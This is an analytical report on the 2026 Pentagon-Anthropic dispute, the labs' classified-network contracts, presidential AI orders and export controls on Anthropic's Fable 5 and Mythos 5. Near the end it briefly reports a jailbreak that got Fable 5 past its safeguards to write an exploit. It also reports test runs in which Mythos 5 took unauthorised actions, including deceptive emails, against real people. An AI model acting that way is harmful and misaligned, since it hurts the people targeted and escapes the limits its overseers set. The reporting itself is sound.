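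The problem is worse when there is little time to act. If a swarm of drones attacked a ship and its officers wanted Claude to direct the defensive guns without human approval, a contract prohibiting this would force them to either break it or call Anthropic for permission. A commander can't rely on a tool that might be unavailable for reasons unrelated to the battle. The Pentagon would also find it difficult to manage several models that each had a different list of prohibited uses.

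Anthropic replies that it never claimed such a veto. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, negotiate terms and end contracts through ordinary procedures, and says the case is not about forcing the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. The company objects that Hegseth bypassed those procedures and used a law aimed at hostile saboteurs to punish an American company for its public statements and negotiating position.

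The limit on weapons is easier to defend than the limit on surveillance. It resembles a product specification. An aircraft manufacturer can tell the air force not to fly above a certain height, and nobody calls that a veto over military operations. If Claude becomes more reliable, Anthropic's stated reason for the weapons limit weakens. The surveillance limit depends more on a political judgement that current law does not protect Americans well enough, and elected officials have a stronger claim than a supplier to make that judgement.

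The term "any lawful use" leaves the executive branch to decide what is lawful, often in secret. Courts and Congress may not learn about a classified surveillance programme for years, if ever. A fixed limit in a contract protects the public against a mistaken or dishonest reading of the law, but only weakly, because Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude. The company did not ask for stronger protection.

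The Pentagon's argument about democracy, if accepted, would justify not buying Claude. It might also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' work on military systems, since Palantir could otherwise reintroduce it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a "clean break" was simpler than examining every contractor's use of Claude. A month earlier, Lin had pointed out that Michael's memorandum did not cite subcontractors as a reason for the designation, and that ordinary procurement rules appear to provide ways to deal with them.

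No version of the argument justifies cutting the Treasury off from Anthropic or telling military suppliers not to trade with the company at all. These measures gave the Pentagon no more control over its own operations, and their main effect was to show other companies what could happen if they refused. At the hearing in California, Lin asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

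### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-connected customers. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the most it could earn from its Pentagon agreement in an average year, and more than a tenth of its annualized revenue in March. Nearly all of the threatened loss would have come from other customers.

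More than a hundred business customers soon contacted Anthropic with questions or doubts about the designation. Many defence contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude, and law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with the company. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with autonomous weapons.

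The lasting damage appears to have been much smaller. Government lawyers cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. In November, its shares sold at a $1.5 trillion valuation. Lin gave the revenue reports little weight because her injunction had already blocked the broadest measures. But the D.C. Circuit never suspended the section 4713 designation, so Anthropic has grown with it in force. A lab of its size can evidently survive exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Nobody knows whether it could have survived a long boycott by every military supplier, including the companies that rent it computers.

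Anthropic's ability to refuse therefore depended on the courts as well as on its private customers. Its lawyers obtained the injunction within a month, but a smaller company might have lost its main customers or investors before a judge could help. Litigation also gives only partial protection, since the injunction did not require any agency to resume using Claude.

According to the D.C. panel's April order, as reported by NTD, the Pentagon had ended its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude and told contractors not to use the company for Pentagon work. The 180-day removal period ended at the start of September. On about 4 September, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael wrote that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was responding as much to confusion inside the government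 as to the court, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken publicly about Anthropic the day before.

The military probably kept using Claude while phasing it out. Hegseth's order allowed for this by requiring Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months. According to Fox News, the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. It did not name the tools, but Poulson has written that Anthropic's model supported the Maven targeting system during that war.

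Officials also wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, a publicly unreleased model with unusual hacking ability, and later gave government partners access. Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials on 17 April. News reports that Anthropic submitted to the court said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model. Part of the department was therefore reportedly adopting a model from a supplier that its leadership had declared a danger. Having a product the government badly wants gives a lab some protection.

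### How rivals responded

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "just straight up lies".

Many employees of Anthropic's competitors took its side. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit, stating that they did so in a personal capacity. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the dangers of AI. They argued that these experts are best placed to recognise a potentially catastrophic misuse.

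The companies were more cautious. Microsoft filed a brief in California in March 2026 supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary block on the Pentagon's designation. But the D.C. Circuit's opinion does not list Microsoft, OpenAI, Google or xAI among Anthropic's supporters. As investors in Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had reason to want it to win, but both also sell to the Pentagon. None of the four filed a brief for the government in the D.C. case either, although at least three could have expected to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion.

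Trade associations backed Anthropic in both courts. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and three other technology groups supported Anthropic's request to suspend the designation, and filed another brief in April (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). In California, trade groups told Lin that their members had seen contracts ended and partnerships frozen, and that suppliers did not know what to do about products they had already built with Claude's help. They feared the government could treat any of their members the way it had treated Anthropic.

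The industry's worry grew after the D.C. Circuit ruled. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling and warned that it increased uncertainty for contractors. The other labs now had two reasons to accept the Pentagon's wording: they could win the work Anthropic had lost, and they had seen that an appeals court would let the defence secretary designate a supplier that refused.

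## The classified-network agreements of 2026

xAI accepted that wording before Anthropic received its ultimatum. By 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, it had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February and Google in late April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies and added an eighth a few hours later, but Anthropic was not among them.

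### What the models do on classified networks

The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level", according to how sensitive their data are. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified information, and Level 6 is for secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official term, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), for the most highly classified systems. The 2026 agreements cover Levels 6 and 7. Until then, Claude had been the only frontier model on the military's classified networks.

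The Pentagon's description of the work is vague. Its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, mentions combining data, understanding a situation better and helping people make decisions in complex operations. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects much of the benefit to come from help with paperwork. She told DefenseScoop, for *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), that staff spend much of their time printing briefing papers, filling in rigid forms and formatting talking points.

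The same networks also support battlefield operations. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. Permission for all lawful uses covers both paperwork and targeting, so any limit on the more dangerous work must come from elsewhere in the contract.

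### How the deals came about

In mid-February a senior official was confident that OpenAI and Google would accept "all lawful use" for classified work, but people familiar with the talks were less sure, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The phrase had made little difference on unclassified systems, which are not used to plan military strikes. OpenAI told Axios that moving to classified systems would require a new or modified agreement.

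The Pentagon then sped up the talks. On 23 February, one source said the Pentagon had contacted OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but that the two sides were still not close. They reached a deal four days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it "definitely rushed".

OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said the military needs strong AI models, and that OpenAI had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready. It also wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

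Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April to put Gemini on classified networks. More than 600 employees, many from its DeepMind lab, had signed a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. They feared that secrecy would keep them from finding out about harmful uses. Unlike the 2018 protest over Project Maven, the letter did not change Google's plans.

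Two months earlier, in February, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. In what appears to be the same contest, OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets. xAI also bid, and Axios reported no such restriction on its role. The three labs made these choices in the same month that the Pentagon was pressing them all to accept one standard for classified work. Google does not appear to have suffered for withdrawing.

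Three of the eight companies in the 1 May announcement, SpaceX (through xAI), OpenAI and Google, had already agreed terms. OpenAI said the announcement referred to its earlier deal. The additions were Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia. Some of the eight had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much it would pay, if anything.

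### The known terms, company by company

The Pentagon's announcement uses the phrase "lawful operational use" for all eight companies, but the agreements' terms differ, at least among those that outsiders have seen.

| Company | Permission | Known limits | Control of safety filters | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | "All lawful use" | None public | Not public | A defence official |
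| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Clauses on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Excerpts that OpenAI published |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | The model "should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | Press reports of the contract |
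| Nvidia | "Lawful operational use" | Use must respect civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law | Not public | An unnamed source |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | None public | Not public | The Pentagon's announcement |

The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven companies had accepted OpenAI's terms, but Google's contract shows that at least one had not. The Miami Herald's *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable" and that the companies had different views of them. If so, the Pentagon objected to the two limits that Anthropic would not give up, or to how firmly Anthropic insisted on them, rather than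 to every limit a supplier might ask for.

The most important known difference concerns safety filters, the software that checks requests and answers and blocks some. OpenAI says it decides how its filters work. Google agreed to change its filters when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A filter is often the only thing that stops a forbidden use as it happens, so Google gave up more control than OpenAI says it gave up in its own agreement.

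Google's written limits are weak too. PYMNTS quotes the contract as stating that the model "is not intended for, and should not be used for" the two sensitive purposes. In contracts, "should" usually doesn't create a duty, as "shall" would. The limit also lapses if there is "appropriate" human oversight, a term the text seen so far doesn't define. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the contract denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

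Nvidia's reported promise adds even less, because the Constitution and the law already bind the Pentagon. Nvidia's deal covers its Nemotron models, which customers use to build AI agents, but not its chips.

### What OpenAI's limits add to the law

OpenAI's three red lines prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. The restrictions in the contract excerpts are narrower. The excerpts allow use for all lawful purposes, then add conditions, most of which refer back to existing law or policy.

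The weapons clause prohibits OpenAI's model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth on 6 July. The main policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that this phrase does not require manual control. A person may assess the situation and launch a weapon that then operates alone. The clause may therefore forbid almost nothing that the Pentagon's own rules allow. Similarly, the clause on high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a human's approval.

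A technical restriction gives OpenAI better protection. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a good argument for weapons that must keep operating after an enemy jams their radio link, but a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. The restriction therefore makes it harder to use OpenAI's models in fully autonomous weapons but does not rule it out.

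The first version of the surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, again with reference to existing authorities. After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March saying the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The new language also records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies.

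The part about purchased data is the most likely to restrict the Pentagon more than the law does. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought data on Americans' movements without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. If the Pentagon has promised not to use OpenAI's models for such tracking, it has given up something its own lawyers consider legal. Amodei had worried about the same gap in the law.

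Critics focus on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies that collect foreigners' communications also pick up many Americans' messages, which they call "incidental" collection and regard as lawful. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording would let the department do as it liked and then say it had not meant to. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would even count using a model to compile dossiers on citizens as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral, but the excerpts do not define "surveillance".

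OpenAI says it is also protected if the law changes, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". The published excerpts support this for only one document, Directive 3000.09, which they cite by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing. They cite the surveillance laws by name, such as the National Security Act of 1947, but Congress has amended those laws many times without changing their names. The clause about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Unpublished parts of the contract may specify which versions of the other laws and policies apply.

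It is also unclear whether the contract excludes the National Security Agency (NSA). OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement. Carson does not believe the contract contains this restriction, partly because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, told a critic on X that she had no obligation to share the contract's wording. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national-security lawyer, said only releasing the contract could settle the matter.

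For lawful uses, the remaining limits on OpenAI's models are the promise about purchased data, the restriction to the cloud and whatever OpenAI's filters block. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. However, Altman told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the military uses the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites. The remaining limits on Google's models are weaker, and none are public for xAI's.

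### Engineers in the commands and a redacted section on oversight

The amended OpenAI contract that The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February. It provides for company engineers to help government staff install and use the system, and allows the Pentagon to send those engineers to "warfighting support settings". These include combatant commands and the smaller headquarters that run operations in one region or for one branch of the armed forces.

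OpenAI presents the same people as a safeguard. It describes security-cleared engineers working with the government, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop", who would help the company check that nobody crosses its red lines. An engineer at a headquarters may well see things that a supplier in San Francisco would miss. But the published clause gives the engineers the job of making the system work, and someone who spends months helping a command in wartime is poorly placed to report that command. It is also unclear what an engineer who saw a forbidden use could do, since the details may be classified.

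OpenAI's amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The section could give OpenAI real powers to inspect and object, or it could give the Pentagon the power to oversee OpenAI. None of the papers released for Google or xAI has such a section. This is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements when The Intercept reported on the records in September.

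### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial models refuse some requests, and many of those refusals would inconvenience the military. For example, the public version of ChatGPT will not help prioritise targets for an airstrike. One of the contract documents defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

Both sides deny that this was ever part of the final agreement. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* sets out how the explanations changed:

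1. The outlet had asked only for final, signed documents. The government released a contract version numbered P00003, which contained the phrase and was not marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to version P00003.
2. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version.
3. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
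4. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such language, and that the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. The Pentagon's spokesperson made a narrower denial, saying the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would also be true if the two sides had signed a contract containing it on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later.

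OpenAI's account is plausible, since government offices do release the wrong documents, and a company that had signed the clause would take a large risk by flatly denying it. But the government's lawyer at first confirmed the document. The later version of 27 February could have settled the question, because it has the same heading about "Mission Models", but the government blacked out the text beneath it. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for the wording.

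A low refusal rate could mean different things. An analyst who studies roadside bombs needs a model that will discuss explosives, and a lab could allow that while still blocking domestic surveillance. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". OpenAI says it does not supply the Pentagon with models with their guardrails off. Khlaaf is also uneasy about private companies deciding what a state may do in war. She thinks those decisions belong to governments, which is close to the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic, although she holds this view for very different reasons.

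### GenAI.mil

Most military staff will use these models through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon intends it for more than 3 million troops, civilian employees and contractors. By 1 May 2026, over 1.3 million people had used it, entering tens of millions of prompts and creating hundreds of thousands of agents.

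The portal's 1.3 million users sent tens of millions of prompts in five months, an average of between 15 and 70 each, or less than one per working day. Some surely use it constantly, and many must have tried it only once or twice. The Pentagon says the tools have cut many tasks "from months to days", but its announcement gives no examples.

Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved for Impact Level 5. OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, is for document-heavy work such as planning, logistics and administration, and users can build custom versions for repeated tasks like travel forms. Officials had also promised Claude, but the dispute over contract terms ended that plan.

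For almost nine months, Google was the only company supplying models to the Pentagon's largest group of AI users, while officials talked about avoiding dependence on one supplier. Anyone who built an agent on the portal in that time used Gemini. Google's rivals now have to persuade those users to start again with a different model, much as they would in a civilian agency that had adopted a competitor's model for a dollar.

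### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump issued a policy for all national-security agencies, based on the lessons his administration had drawn from the Anthropic dispute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden, orders agencies to adopt commercial AI faster and to revise their purchasing within 120 days so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers.

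Two other provisions affect the labs' independence more directly. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors, so a lab could not avoid it by selling through Palantir. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as testing and sharing threat intelligence. Such an exception would fit the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos.

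The memorandum does not mention usage limits. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) nevertheless interprets it as an order to end contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Given the history, officials will probably apply it that way. But the text is about a company's *capability* to interfere, and a limit that exists only in writing does not give a supplier that capability. Anthropic told the California court that it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it.

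OpenAI may have more trouble with this provision than Anthropic would. OpenAI says it runs its own safety filters on the Pentagon's system and updates them as it sees fit. A filter prevents a use when it blocks a request, and an update could count as a material modification that needs approval. The safeguards that OpenAI considers stronger than Anthropic's are therefore the kind of control that agencies must eliminate under the memorandum. The Pentagon could accept them anyway, perhaps because it knows about the filters and has approved them, but OpenAI would then keep its discretion only as long as officials allowed it.

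The memorandum also required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Any change would matter for OpenAI's contract, which relies on that directive for much of its limit on weapons.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gives two former officials' assessments of the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government depends on technology it can neither build nor easily give up, and is using contracts to gain some leverage over the companies. He supports much of this, but notes that the memorandum prohibits "unlawful" surveillance without settling whether the lab, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is unlawful. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official,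 finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, especially in keeping commanders accountable. He doubts whether people will trust this administration to apply the policy, and asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology.

Other parts of the order would bring the labs and the state closer together. It directs agencies to offer willing companies help with threat intelligence, physical security and personnel vetting. It also creates a reserve of AI experts from outside government whom agencies could call on. Crowell & Moring asks whether taking part might become an unspoken condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

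### Protection against lock-in, or pressure on Anthropic

The Pentagon says that having many suppliers prevents "vendor lock", or dependence on a single one. In February defence officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude on classified systems would be very difficult. Michael said in May that the department had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Kahn told DefenseScoop that a choice of models also helps users learn, because they can compare answers and see that the systems make different mistakes.

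However, the count of eight suppliers overstates the range of models available. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide cloud computing. Reflection had not publicly released a model when the Pentagon chose it, according to Warren, who asked Hegseth to explain the selection. That leaves three frontier labs and Nvidia's open models. If the department had wanted only variety, it would also have kept Claude.

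In her July letter, Warren offers another explanation, that the Pentagon was using its talks with other suppliers to make Anthropic drop its limits. She cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would have this effect. The timing supports her explanation, since the Pentagon hurried its talks with OpenAI and Google while it was threatening Anthropic. Michael's remarks on CNBC also support it, because he linked the search for new suppliers to one partner's reluctance to work on the Pentagon's terms.

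The two explanations are compatible. Any buyer that finds a second supplier becomes less dependent on the first and gains bargaining power over it. That is not improper, and a military that had just fallen out with its only supplier would have been negligent not to look for others. Warren's charge becomes more serious if the Pentagon gave rivals terms that it had refused to give Anthropic. She asked Hegseth whether it had, and whether all eight companies had the same contract.

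If OpenAI's surveillance clause binds the Pentagon in the way OpenAI says, the department granted OpenAI on 2 March much of what it had blacklisted another company for requesting on 27 February. If the clause does not bind the Pentagon, OpenAI has publicly claimed a protection it does not have.

The rival deals did not pressure Anthropic into signing, and the company went to court instead. The deals did more to weaken the other labs' bargaining position, because the Pentagon now has at least two substitutes for each of them on the same networks.

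The deals also created forums for the labs to meet. OpenAI says that the Pentagon plans a working group of leaders from frontier labs, cloud providers and the department to discuss new capabilities and privacy. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes Google describing itself as part of "a broad consortium" serving national security. A discussion forum would let officials put the same request to every lab at once and let each lab see how its competitors respond, though it would not give the Pentagon authority over its members.

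### What Congress has asked for

Warren sent Hegseth ten questions and set a deadline of 20 July. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts, details of any AI used to select targets, and an explanation of whether the agreements permit incidental surveillance. She had also written about military AI in March, and in July she complained that the department was still refusing to answer Congress or the public. Any reply from Hegseth since then has not made the contracts public. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the classified-network agreements with Google and xAI.

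Existing law gives Congress a little information. Under the 2026 defence authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees in writing within 30 days if it waives Directive 3000.09 for a weapon (Basumallik et al.). An earlier act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive itself, so some members may know about a revision that the public has not seen.

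The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028. It defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool that only a few dozen specialists use could fall outside the definition.

The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was unfinished in mid-October. The full House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents, an update of policy on autonomous systems and a framework for deploying new models quickly. The Senate committee's version would let the Pentagon create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. That month, the Center for American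 Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to add "robust guardrails". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" to give a human operator time to think before an AI weapon fires.

A separate bipartisan Senate bill would make the Pentagon set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies' reports could help Congress get information that the Pentagon has not provided.

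An executive order of 20 November makes that route harder. Crowell & Moring explains that federal contractors must now tell the White House and their agency immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold any communications that officials say are covered by executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain discussions confidential. Before showing a Senate committee its correspondence with the Pentagon, a lab would have to notify the White House, which could tell the lab to withhold it.

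## Government review of who gets new models

The labs' government contracts set the terms on which federal staff use AI. In June 2026, officials also began to influence which other customers could have a new model, and when. A lab that dislikes a contract term can give up one customer, as Anthropic did when it refused the "any lawful use" term. But this would not lift a restriction on release, which cuts the lab off from the private buyers whose revenue allowed Anthropic to refuse.

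The concern behind the review was hacking. Criminals can use a model that finds and exploits software flaws, but the people who maintain the software can use it to fix the flaws first, so it matters who gets access earliest. Until the summer, the labs decided this themselves. Anthropic gave its Mythos models to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models and had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them.

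### Executive Order 14409

President Trump chose voluntary early access. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and its text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets out how the process should work:

1. National-security and cybersecurity agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
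3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The White House shortened the period after companies argued that it would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

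A developer may struggle to predict whether its model will qualify as a covered frontier model. The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and the tests used to decide which models qualify are secret. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to show major models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, before release. The order added classified evaluation and let the NSA's director decide which models are covered.

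Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers still decide when to release a model and that the government has no veto. The firm also warned that the voluntary terms could become part of procurement standards and contracts, where a company that declined them would lose business.

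The disclaimer protects the labs less than it seems to. It applies only to section 3, so officials can still restrict a model under another law. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. If officials began to treat the process as compulsory, a lab could sue only under other law, for example by arguing that the officials had exceeded the powers Congress gave them.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

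The Commerce Department turned to another law ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend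 access* (2026) said the company had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

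The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign spies. But it found no precedent for using that regulation to cover every foreign person, including people in allied countries. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

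The letter did not describe the danger. According to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers. The researchers had found a way to *jailbreak* Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

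Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all could write the same exploit. If that result is right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but other companies could check it.

Officials could still have reasonably worried, because only the safeguards kept ordinary Fable users from the abilities of Mythos, and one jailbreak may be a sign that others exist. Those abilities showed in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which in July recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including deceptive emails. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, as Nolan (2026) notes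 in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

The department's procedure is harder to defend than its concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said there had been no interagency review because this kind of letter does not require one. An ordinary export licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. The lighter procedure might suit a shipment of machine parts, but here the department used it to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening.

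In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans had already asked Lutnick for his evidence. They wanted to know whether other public models had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and whether the department had skipped a public notice that the 2018 law requires.

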